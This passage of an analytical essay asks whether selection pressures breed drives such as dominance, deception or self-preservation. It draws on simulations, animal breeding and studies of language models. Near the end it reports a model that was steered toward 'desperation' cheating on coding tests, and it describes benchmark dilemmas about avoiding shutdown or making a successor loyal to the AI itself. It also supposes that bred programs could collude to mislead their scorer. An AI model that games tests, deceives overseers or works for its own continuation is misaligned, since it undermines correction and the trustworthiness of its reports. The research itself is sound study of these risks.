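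Nobody has a reason to support a man who admits he wants power for its perks, and a modest woman has nothing special to promise. A liar may get caught, because people have evolved to detect lies. But a man who overrates himself can make a grand promise and mean it. In a tribe where everyone else judged themselves accurately, a mutation that caused this mistake would spread. Eventually, people would seek power and sincerely believe they were seeking it for the good of others.

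*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (Von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) similarly argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others without showing the signs that give conscious liars away. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) provides some evidence that it does help, finding that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This fits the story of the four candidates, though it doesn't show whether overconfidence evolved because it helps people deceive others.

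To reproduce the tendency in an AI, Yudkowsky wrote, a breeder would have to supply three things:

- **Competition and cooperation.** The programs need something to compete for and supporters who can help them get it. If the breeder gives each program a separate exam, it has nobody to win over, and overrating itself only leads to bad decisions.
- **Lying and truth-telling.** The programs must be able to make claims that others act on and cannot easily check. If every voter can look up how well each candidate would do the job, a sincere boast is worth no more than a false one.
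- **Outward signs of belief that are hard to fake.** Humans have faces and voices that tend to show whether they believe what they are saying. Without such signs, the liar does as well as the man who fools himself, and she also knows the truth when she has to make decisions. Selection would then favour plain lying, at least until listeners stopped believing anyone.

A computer model gives some support to this last prediction. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) simulated players competing with their neighbours for a resource in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*. Each player has a real ability, a degree of overconfidence that inflates its own estimate of that ability, and a degree of bluffing that inflates its rivals' estimate. Only a fight reveals the players' real abilities. Bluffing evolved to a higher level than overconfidence in every kind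 of network they tried. When nobody punished exposed bluffers, the players who bluffed least died out first, and overconfidence then rose among the survivors. So lying did better than overconfidence when there were no telltale signs, but overconfidence evolved too, which Yudkowsky's list doesn't explain.

Yudkowsky thought that this combination of conditions "couldn't happen by accident". That seems right for a chess tournament, but less so for programs that negotiate with each other in words, which already meet the first two conditions. A breeder might even add the third as a safety measure, by checking the programs' internal states for signs of lying and deleting every liar. A program that sincerely overrates itself would pass, just as the third candidate did.

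### The same kind of list for dominance and possessions

Yudkowsky didn't list the conditions for evolving a wish to dominate others or to own things. The list below is reasoned from his method and is not an experimental result, although research on animals supports parts of it.

| Condition | Dominance without it | Acquisition without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated encounters | Winning today brings no advantage tomorrow, so there is no lasting rank to want | An owner who drives off a thief gains nothing from the thief's learning to stay away |
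| Scarce resources that an individual can hold | High rank gives access to nothing | Keeping things is no better than taking them when needed |
| Recognition of rivals | Every contest starts afresh | Thieves cannot learn which owners fight back |
| Costly fights | Losers have no reason to give way | Thieves have no reason to respect an owner |
| Copying that depends on the outcome | Winners leave no more copies than losers | Owners leave no more copies than anyone else |

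*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) modelled the evolution of dominance in groups of eight animals. Each pair had up to ten contests in a season. The animals learned from these contests which opponents to challenge and which to avoid, and higher-ranking animals had more offspring. Most pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. But when the researchers removed every cost of fighting, no hierarchy formed. The animals kept fighting, and the stronger ones had no more offspring than the weaker ones.

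Fights can also be too destructive for a hierarchy to develop. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. A queen that backed down would have no future. A breeder who holds a single match and deletes the loser puts programs in the same position. That would favour winning regardless of the harm suffered, but it wouldn't produce an interest in rank, because no loser survives to hold a lower one.

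Recognition seems easier to replace. *Rival assessment among northern elephant seals* reports that male elephant seals recognise their opponents and retreat or attack depending on how earlier encounters went. But according to *Parrot politics*, a study of wild parrots, the patch on a house sparrow's throat may show how well it fights, so that even strangers can judge whether to challenge it. A breeder might therefore get something like dominance among programs that never remember one another, if each displays a reliable sign of its strength.

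An instinct to guard possessions depends heavily on how the resource is spread out. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, explain that animals usually defend food most when it is moderately abundant. If food is very sparse, the area is too large to guard, and if it is everywhere, guarding it wastes time that could be spent eating. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (2001) presents a mathematical model which predicts that harsh conditions favour hoarding, but that dominant animals will hoard only if they are more likely than thieves to recover what they hid. By the same logic, hoarding computer memory would bring programs little benefit if any other program could overwrite it.

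Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, examined how ownership could evolve among animals that at first never defend anything. Say that a thief takes an amount *T* if the owner does nothing and a smaller amount *S* if the owner fights, and that the fight costs the owner *C*. If thieves can't tell one owner from another, fighting pays only when

*T* − *S* > *C*

With *T* = 5, *S* = 3 and *C* = 4, the owner loses 4 by fighting to save 2, so defence dies out. But fighting can reduce the owner's losses if thieves remember who attacked them. An owner who never fights loses 5 every day. An owner who always fights loses 7 when a thief comes, but only 0.7 a day on average if thieves learn to come one day in ten. In the researchers' simulations, when thieves could not adjust to the owner, ownership evolved only if *C* was very low. When they could, it also evolved when *C* was high, and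 sometimes even when fighting saved no food.

The rule for copying may matter most to a breeder, because she chooses it directly. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) describes a second model, in which dominant animals can evolve a tendency to stop those below them from breeding. When an animal's success depended on how it compared with the rest of its own group, the strength of this interference evolved to about 6.8, enough to nearly eliminate breeding by subordinates. When success depended on comparison with the whole population of 500 groups, the strength was only 0.02, because harming seven neighbours does little to help an animal compete with thousands of others. A breeder who keeps the best program from each small group therefore rewards programs for sabotaging their neighbours, while one who keeps the best programs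 overall mostly doesn't.

### Testing a part or testing a whole agent

A breeder can avoid most of these conditions by evolving one component at a time. For example, the breeder can score many versions of an AI's memory-lookup routine on speed and accuracy, then put the best one back into the AI. The routine doesn't interact with rivals or control any resources. It only returns the right record or the wrong one, so a drive to dominate would not improve its score.

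Yudkowsky added that the breeder could exclude the AI's goals from mutation. If a component began to take over the work of the goal system, its outputs would change and it would fail its own test. He considered this less dangerous than breeding whole AIs, but still not safe, because a complicated enough mutation might eventually pass the tests.

When the breeder tests whole agents, anything an agent does can affect its score. It might solve the problem, but it might also waste a rival's time or flatter the judge, and selection will favour these methods if they raise its score. The breeder still has to test whole agents at some point, because parts that do well separately may not work together.

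However, whole agents don't have to interact with each other. Yudkowsky thought a breeder could probably get all the benefits of controlled evolution by giving each AI its own set of cognitive tests. Even if the AI's goals were free to mutate, he expected it to end up wanting to solve whatever problem it was given, because this is the simplest goal that earns a high score and selfishness would not help it solve the problem better.

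Components, however, can compete with one another. Suppose several planning routines inside one program bid for processor time, and the breeder copies the routine that gets the most work done. Processor time is then scarce, and one routine can keep it from the others. Whether the things being tested can affect one another's scores therefore matters more than their size.

### How exact the copy has to be

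Yudkowsky claims that a breeder would have to duplicate the original selection pressure exactly to reproduce an instinct. This is most convincing for an instinct as elaborate as sincere political self-deception. Simpler, related instincts may evolve under pressures that match the original much less closely.

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) showed this for exaggerated self-belief. In its model, two individuals decide whether to claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither can lie, judge the other's strength exactly, or see how confident the other is.

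A simplified case shows why overconfidence pays. Imagine an animal that has no idea whether it is stronger than its rival, and a rival that makes a claim half the time. If our animal makes a claim, it gets *r* without a fight half the time, wins a fight a quarter of the time and loses one a quarter of the time. On average it gains

½*r* + ¼(*r* − *c*) + ¼(−*c*) = ¾*r* − ½*c*

This is more than zero whenever *r* is greater than two-thirds of *c*. For example, if the food is worth 3 and a fight costs 2, an animal in doubt should try for the food, and overrating itself would lead it to do so. In Johnson and Fowler's simulations, overconfidence took over once *r* was more than about 0.7 times *c*. In a simpler version with errors of judgement all the same size, it was certain to take over only when *r* was more than 1.5 times *c*. When the prize was small compared with the cost of a fight, the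 animals became underconfident instead.

This kind of overconfidence requires competition, but not cooperation, lying or revealing facial expressions. It is also cruder than the trait Yudkowsky described, because the animal overestimates its strength but doesn't falsely believe it is serving the tribe. Acquisitiveness can be even cruder. The maze-running network had no rivals, yet it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

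A breeder could provide a contested resource without intending to. To save money, she might run a hundred agents on one machine with limited memory and copy those that finish the most work. An agent that seizes memory before it needs it will then finish more work than one that waits. If the agents also remember who gives way, most of the conditions for dominance are present. If she noticed the problem, she could prevent it by giving every agent a fixed share of memory. She could also select against grabbing, since *The Selfish Machine* points out that people who breed AIs can choose traits such as docility.

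A rough copy of a human drive could well be more dangerous than an exact one. Yudkowsky warned against deliberately giving an AI a simple goal of valuing itself, because it would be selfish like a bacterium, without the usual human limits. The agents on the shared machine might turn out this way, because their breeding would reward them for taking memory but not for limiting how much they took.

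## Experiments that selected for behaviour in programs, robots and animals

Breeding experiments directly test Yudkowsky's claim, because the experimenters know what they rewarded. If he was right, a complicated behaviour should appear when something in the set-up favours it, and not otherwise.

### Programs that evolved a logic function

The most detailed of these experiments on software used Avida, a computer system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. About one in 400 instructions was copied incorrectly. Each new program replaced one nearby, so programs that copied themselves faster gradually took over. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations.

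A program could earn extra processing time, and so copy itself faster, by performing logical operations on binary numbers. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Only one of the 26 available instructions does any logic, and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU, along with other instructions that fetch and store the numbers. The shortest program the researchers could write by hand for EQU had 19 instructions. The researchers multiplied a program's speed by 2 for each of the two easiest operations, by 4, 8 or 16 for six harder ones, and by 32 for EQU.

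| What earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

All fifty populations in the last row failed, even though they tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when every operation earned a reward. Success may still have been possible, since fifty populations with a 5% chance each would all fail about one time in thirteen. But rewarding the finished ability was clearly much less effective without also rewarding simpler abilities along the way. The imaginary retaliation instinct, which began with thrashing about, also depended on useful early stages.

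One population's first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 had already evolved a role in simpler operations. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU more than halved its carriers' rate of reproduction, but without it the final mutation would not have produced EQU.

Lenski and colleagues did not test whether EQU could evolve without a reward of its own, but they examined the mutation that completed EQU in each of the 23 successful populations. In 20 of them, the mutation would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing, usually because it broke a simpler operation. In the other three, it would have spread anyway, so EQU could occasionally have appeared without being rewarded.

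A complex ability needs selection to maintain it as well as to build it. Without a reward for EQU, the 60-instruction program's descendants would probably have lost the ability. Rewards for other abilities protected some of the 35 instructions that EQU needed, but between 10 and 13 of them were useful only for EQU. At a rate of one error per 400 instructions copied, mutations would have damaged at least one of these in about half of the descendants within 30 generations.

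These results support Yudkowsky's view that complex functional adaptations need a selection pressure, but they give less support to his word "exactly". None of the eight simpler operations was essential, and the successful populations took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU. A breeder who wanted a complicated instinct would need some series of useful stages, but not necessarily the one that produced it in humans.

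### Abilities that the score left out

In Avida, the researchers rewarded EQU directly, but an ability can also evolve because it helps with something else that is rewarded. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, evolved Avida programs in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. Programs in one population evolved a way to count their own steps, although counting was only indirectly useful for reproduction.

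Robots provide an example closer to a human drive. The roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller bred robots with small neural networks whose connection strengths started out random. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a population of 100 wheeled robots that scored points for turning their wheels fast and keeping away from walls. Each trial lasted 150 time steps, but a robot's simulated battery ran down after 50. Driving over a black patch in one corner recharged the battery at once, but robots scored no points for recharging.

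After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and returned to the charger with about 10% of their power left. They left as soon as they could turn round, because the charging corner was close to the walls and earned them few points. A robot that never recharged would have spent two-thirds of each trial standing still.

The researchers had set up the battery to see whether homing would evolve. But someone who only wanted fast robots, and gave them ordinary batteries, could have produced the same behaviour unintentionally. Yudkowsky expected no self-preservation in a bred chess program, but the same reasoning predicts it in these robots, because their power could run out during the test.

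The robots' return to the charger was close to a drive in its own right. They could not sense the time, so they would presumably have gone back to recharge even just before a trial ended, when the extra power was useless. The drive was still very limited, because they did not guard the charger or stay there to keep the battery full. Nothing in the arena would have rewarded them for doing so.

Another of these experiments pitted 80 predator robots against 80 prey robots. The sooner a predator touched its prey, the higher the predator scored and the lower the prey scored. Within 100 generations the robots had evolved chases, ambushes and several methods of escape. At one stage the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because they nearly always caught the prey before they could hit one. Yudkowsky predicted this loss for anything the test no longer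 measures. The predators also did not need hunger or anger, since a network that steered towards the prey already scored well.

### Robots that revealed food and robots that hid it

Deception, which looks like a more human failing, evolved in a test that rewarded only feeding. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. Each arena contained food and poison, which both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. A robot gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the others, without losing points. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might lose its place.

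The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were clones of each other or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best 20% of individual robots or the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

When clones competed as colonies, useful signals evolved in all 20 runs. In 12 runs the robots mostly lit up near the food and approached blue light, and in the other eight they mostly lit up near the poison and generally avoided blue light. The food signal worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197. But populations that had settled on the poison signal did not switch, because a robot that changed its behaviour on its own would have misled the others.

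Unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to light up away from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still tended to approach blue light, so the signal drew them to the wrong place. These colonies fed less well than similar colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. A robot that kept rivals away from the food was more likely to keep its own place there, so deception evolved even though nobody had rewarded it.

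Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this change generation by generation. They used the same population size, 20 separate runs and unrelated robots selected as individuals. At first the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there than elsewhere, and robots evolved to approach the light. A robot that lit up while feeding then attracted competitors. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

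The robots never became completely secretive. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues found that as blue light became less informative, the robots grew less attracted to it. Lighting up near the food then put a robot at less of a disadvantage, so the pressure for secrecy weakened as secrecy spread. The robots never stopped responding to the light, whereas Yudkowsky's story about four would-be chiefs implied that lying helps the liar until listeners stop believing anyone.

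The robots' deception was very simple. The network in the 2007 experiment had only ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections, so a strongly negative connection between the food sensor and the light could be enough to keep a robot's light off while it fed. The robots had no concept of false beliefs in others. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on studying animal behaviour with artificial agents, recommends comparing deceivers by how complex and flexible their deception is, because even very simple systems can deceive.

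These results still suggest that a breeder cannot predict an agent's behaviour from the fitness test alone. The test only counted food as good and poison as bad. The pressure to deceive came from the crowded feeding place, the lights and the rule for choosing parents. Changing either the robots' relatedness or the selection rule was enough to produce useful signals. But both changes had drawbacks in some circumstances. Among robots without lights, unrelated ones selected by colony had the lowest scores, probably because good colonies contain some poor foragers, and colony selection copies them too.

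### Helping relatives

The opposite of hiding food is giving it away. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a costly act of help spreads when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what others gain and *r* is how closely related they are. Biologists find this hard to test in animals because they can rarely measure the costs and benefits. With robots, the experimenters can choose them.

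Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated 1,600 robots in groups of eight. Each robot pushed food items to a white wall, and one output of its network decided whether to keep the reward or share it equally among the other seven. The researchers combined five degrees of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 populations for 500 generations.

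Suppose that keeping an item is worth 1 to the finder and sharing it is worth 4 to the others in total. In a group with a relatedness of 0.75, *rb* is 3, more than 1, so sharing should spread. If keeping the item is worth 3 and relatedness is only 0.25, *rb* is 1, less than 3, so sharing should die out. The populations behaved as the rule predicted in every combination. Where *rb* equalled the value of keeping the item, the robots still shared about half of their food, as they had at the start.

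Because the option to share was built in, selection only had to adjust how often the robots used it. Floreano and Keller describe an earlier experiment without a built-in option to share. Robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone, which earned a point for the pusher, or work together on large tokens, which were harder to move but earned a point for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots always specialised in the small tokens, while clones mainly pushed the large ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in all 20 runs.

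Unrelated robots may even avoid helping each other. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, pairs of robots from a population of 100 evolved for 500 generations, in ten runs with clones and ten with unrelated partners. Helping became common among the clones. Unrelated robots helped less often when they could see their partner than when they could not and helped only by chance, so they were avoiding each other.

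The robots did not need affection for relatives to share food. They could not recognise one another or remember earlier meetings, and those bred among clones would presumably have shared just as freely with unrelated robots. They had a general habit of sharing that had been beneficial in the groups where it evolved.

In software, a breeder can easily make the members of a group related by filling it with copies of the same program. Selecting the copies as a group tends to favour helpful behaviour towards each other, so a contest between programs doesn't have to make them selfish. But programs that help each other won't necessarily help people, and they could just as well evolve to work together to mislead the person who scores them.

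### Foxes that were already fairly tame

Animal breeders have an advantage over people who start with random networks, because animals already have instincts. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his team in Novosibirsk began breeding silver foxes for tameness. They started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and tested how each fox reacted when someone put a hand into its cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original foxes were fearful, aggressive or both, and the researchers bred from about the tamest 10% in each generation. Within about ten generations they had foxes that sought human company, much as puppies do.

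This kind of change can be fast because it needs no new mutations. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest tenth of the population averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If their cubs inherit 30% of that advantage, the average rises by about half a standard deviation per generation. After five generations, an average fox would be about as tame as the tamest of the 130 founders, and after ten it would be far tamer than any of them. The estimate assumes that useful genetic differences don't run out, but it shows how ten generations could be enough. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, also concludes that the rapid change probably came from differences already present among the founders.

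Those founders were farm-bred rather than wild. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. A Canadian promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian farm foxes sitting calmly in people's arms, and Belyaev later selected the calmest of their descendants. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

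Lord and colleagues found that most of the side effects for which the experiment is mainly famous existed on the Canadian farms before it began, and that breeders there had deliberately selected for white markings. This challenges the usual account, in which selection for tameness alone also produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. If that account were true, it would be a reason for caution in using domestication as a model for developing AI, because selecting for one desirable trait could bring many unrelated ones. White patches did become more common in Belyaev's tame foxes, at 12% compared with 1% in unselected ones, and curly tails reached 9% compared with 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were very rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

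Chance could explain even the larger differences, because random changes in gene frequency are larger in small populations. Nobody had shown that the tamer individuals within the selected line were more likely to have the markings, as one would expect if the same genes caused both tameness and markings. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports the criticism. In its small samples of skulls, wild foxes differed more from both groups of farmed foxes than the two farmed groups did from each other. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' history but calls their criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive.

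The change in behaviour itself is undisputed. It shows that a breeder can deliberately and quickly weaken fear and aggression in an animal that already varies in both. It is much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to create either trait from nothing.

### Hens and the cages they shared

The hardest case for Yudkowsky's argument comes from egg farming, where breeding only for egg output might also produce aggression. Hens kept together in cages sometimes injure or kill each other by pecking, which is why farmers trim their beaks. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorn hens to live in shared cages without harming each other. He caged daughters of the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how the group had done (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

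Between the second and sixth generations, the hens' annual death rate fell from 68% to 8.8%, with most of the improvement by the third generation. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen, mostly because the hens lived longer. They survived for an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, while the rate at which living hens laid rose by about a third.

Muir did not breed a line from the best individual layers, so his experiment does not show that doing so would have made the hens more violent. He bred his line for both survival and egg production, according to *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion study of the hens' behaviour. His comparison hens were unselected and lived one to a cage, so better feeding or housing over the years could explain some of the fall in deaths. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because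 the death rate fell by nearly 60 percentage points in four generations.

The worry about individual selection therefore rests on theory and on evidence from other species. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that poultry geneticists separate a gene's direct effect, on the animal that carries it, from its associative effect, on that animal's companions. For example, in cages of nine hens, a gene might make its carrier push the others away from the feeder, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year and each of her eight cage-mates lays 3 fewer.

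If the breeder mixes unrelated hens at random and keeps the best layers, the gene spreads, because carriers lay 10 more eggs than other hens with similar companions. Once every hen has the gene, each gains 10 eggs from her own copy but loses 24 because each of her eight cagemates reduces her laying by 3, so selecting the best layers has lowered production by 14 eggs per hen. If the breeder instead selects whole cages by their total egg production, the gene disappears, because each carrier reduces her cage's total by 14.

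Experiments on other species partly fit this account. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of livestock research, reports that selecting whole groups of flour beetles changed their population size, and selecting groups of *Arabidopsis* plants changed their leaf area. Selecting individuals changed neither trait, though it didn't cause a loss like the one in the hen example. According to the review, the plant results suggest that genes for larger leaves also held back neighbouring plants.

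*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of quail, finds that selection between groups works best when the groups are small, made up of close relatives and mostly closed to outsiders, and when groups that fail leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think this combination is rare in the wild, so Muir's success doesn't mean that nature often works this way. A poultry breeder can arrange all of these conditions, and so can someone who breeds programs, by copying or deleting whole groups at a time.

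Selection for egg count acts on everything that affects the count, and in a crowded cage that includes how a hen treats the others. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument was based on the fitness test, but an egg count does not directly measure aggression. His rule therefore holds only if "selection pressure" means the whole breeding setup, including the housing. A breeder would have to know that setup very well to rule out an unwanted behaviour, and might not notice the part that matters, so the rule is less reassuring than it first seems.

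However, hens already peck their rivals, so breeding only has to increase or reduce existing aggression. Housing can matter as much as genes. Muir's unselected hens, each caged alone, had a death rate of 9.1%, almost the same as that of his group-housed hens after six generations of selection. Testing each AI separately, as Yudkowsky suggests, has the same advantage as housing each hen alone.

### How far the results carry over to software

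The experiments differ greatly in how long the behaviour took to appear, and much of the difference comes from what the breeders started with.

| Behaviour | Did the score name it? | Starting point | Approximate generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing EQU | Yes | Programs that could only copy themselves | 4,400 in the population studied most closely |
| Returning to the charger | No | Random networks | 200 |
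| Staying dark near food | No | Random networks | 50 |
| Tameness in foxes | Yes | Farm foxes, some already calm | 10 |
| Survival in shared cages | Yes, along with eggs | Hens that already had social instincts | 4 |

The behaviours that nobody specified were simple. A robot could learn to turn off its light near food by changing very few connections, whereas EQU needed dozens of instructions and a series of rewards. This is roughly what the theory of complex adaptations predicts. Accidental pressures are likely to produce crude habits of grabbing, hiding or staying powered, and much less likely to produce something as elaborate as human vengefulness.

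None of the experiments produced anything like revenge or a desire for rank, but most of them gave such traits little opportunity to evolve. The foraging robots could not tell each other apart or remember who had pushed them away from the food, so they lacked some of the conditions for dominance. Their failure to evolve it is therefore weak evidence about whether agents that keep records of one another would.

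The robots' networks were also too small to reason, so any useful behaviour had to be a reflex, as it was in early animals. A more capable program in the same arena might work out that a light near the food attracts competitors, switch it off, and turn it back on when food was plentiful. The same selection pressure would then have produced an instrumental goal instead of an instinct. Experiments on networks with a few dozen connections can show which situations reward deception or selfishness, but not which kind of motive a larger system would develop.

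Another weakness of simulations, Floreano and Keller note, is that evolved robots may exploit peculiarities of the environment they evolved in and then perform much worse when those are missing. Testing the robots in several environments, or adding random variation to the simulation, reduces the problem. An unwanted habit that depends on its environment in this way may fail to appear outside the laboratory because its trigger is absent, or it may stay hidden during testing and appear only in surroundings that the breeder never tried.

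Results from animals are a poor guide to breeding from a random network, but they may be more relevant to a trained language model, which has already learned to continue stories in which people bargain, boast, threaten and forgive. Selection among altered copies might strengthen one of these existing patterns, which could make the process more like breeding foxes than evolving programs in Avida. A few rounds of selection might make a large difference if the model already tends to act out these patterns as well as describe them.

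## Observation: what language models take from human text

Language models did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people whose ancestors fought over food and rank. To predict how a story continues after a man is punched on the nose, a network has to learn that people in his position get angry and often hit back. That knowledge alone would not make the network act like a person, but a language model writes its own replies with the same machinery it uses to predict what people will say and do. Developers then train it to write as a helpful assistant, and where that training gives no guidance, the model may rely on what it has learned about people.

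Yudkowsky expected that only a fairly stupid AI, one with little sense of context, would learn to "punch back" from human literature. Current models are much better at matching a reaction to its context, so they could copy human reactions without being stupid in that way. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do, and whether they also acquire anything like a drive along with the reactions.

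### Changing the stories about AI

The most direct way to find out what a model takes from its training text is to change the text and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. All four trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments, mostly ordinary web text, and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

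The researchers trained one model on unaltered web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus a small amount (about 1%) of invented news articles, research papers and science fiction. One set of these documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high, while the other showed them behaving well, often after considering and rejecting the bad option.

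The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that put "an AI assistant" in a difficult situation and offered two actions. The bad action would help the AI preserve itself, gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other aim against its makers' wishes. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in only about two-thirds of the questions.

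| Training text about AI | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs showed no overall preference for power or survival. It had only lost the ordinary model's slight preference for good behaviour. The good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to situations that none of the documents described.

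All four models were trained on text about ambitious, greedy and vengeful people. If that were enough to give a model those motives, changing 1% of the text should not have made so much difference. A model seems to learn separately how people behave and how AIs behave, and to rely heavily on the text about AIs when it answers as one. The researchers never varied the text about people, so the experiment can't show how much the models took from it. The model trained on very little text about AI still made the bad choice in 22% to 31% of cases, which could reflect human motives or just poor judgement.

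Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same sample conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it.

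The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did only one training run for each kind of text. Choosing a power-seeking answer is also very different from seeking power. Still, this is the only experiment described here that changes the training text itself, so it is the best evidence that a model's apparent motives depend on that text.

### Emotions learned from stories

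Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for human-like reactions inside a finished model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, including "greedy", "vengeful" and "vindictive". The model wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion and was not allowed to name the emotion in them.

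When a model reads a story, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations. The researchers averaged these over all the stories about, say, desperation and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

*v*(desperate) = average activation in desperate stories − average activation in all stories

The researchers filtered out some irrelevant variation and called the result an emotion vector, the direction in which the model's activations shift when a passage involves desperation. They could then steer the model by adding a small amount of this vector to its activations while it worked. At a strength of 0.05, the addition is 5% of the activations' typical size.

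Steering changed what the model preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some alternative half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile".

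Steering also changed how often the model cheated. The team gave it programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. When steered toward desperation, the model sometimes cheated while giving calm, methodical explanations, so the vector does more than make its writing emotional.

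Most of this machinery seems to come from human text. The researchers compared the finished model with its base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The emotion vectors' responses in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on emotionally neutral questions and 0.67 on distressing or provocative ones. The two versions also had similar preferences, except that the finished model had a stronger preference against harmful tasks. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also supports this. Steering with emotions had the expected effect in all nine models tested, including five base models.

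Training as an assistant weakened activity linked to spite and exuberance and strengthened activity linked to brooding and gloom. When the researchers asked the model how it felt about possibly being retired by Anthropic, the base model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The finished model replied that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence." These are single replies, but they don't fit the idea that human text supplies a fear of death and later training suppresses it. The base model was probably imitating the way people describe AI assistants.

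The resemblance to human emotion has limits. A person who gets bad news may stay sad while reading something cheerful, whereas these vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model also uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in a novel, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no separate set for the assistant.

### When a model resists being replaced

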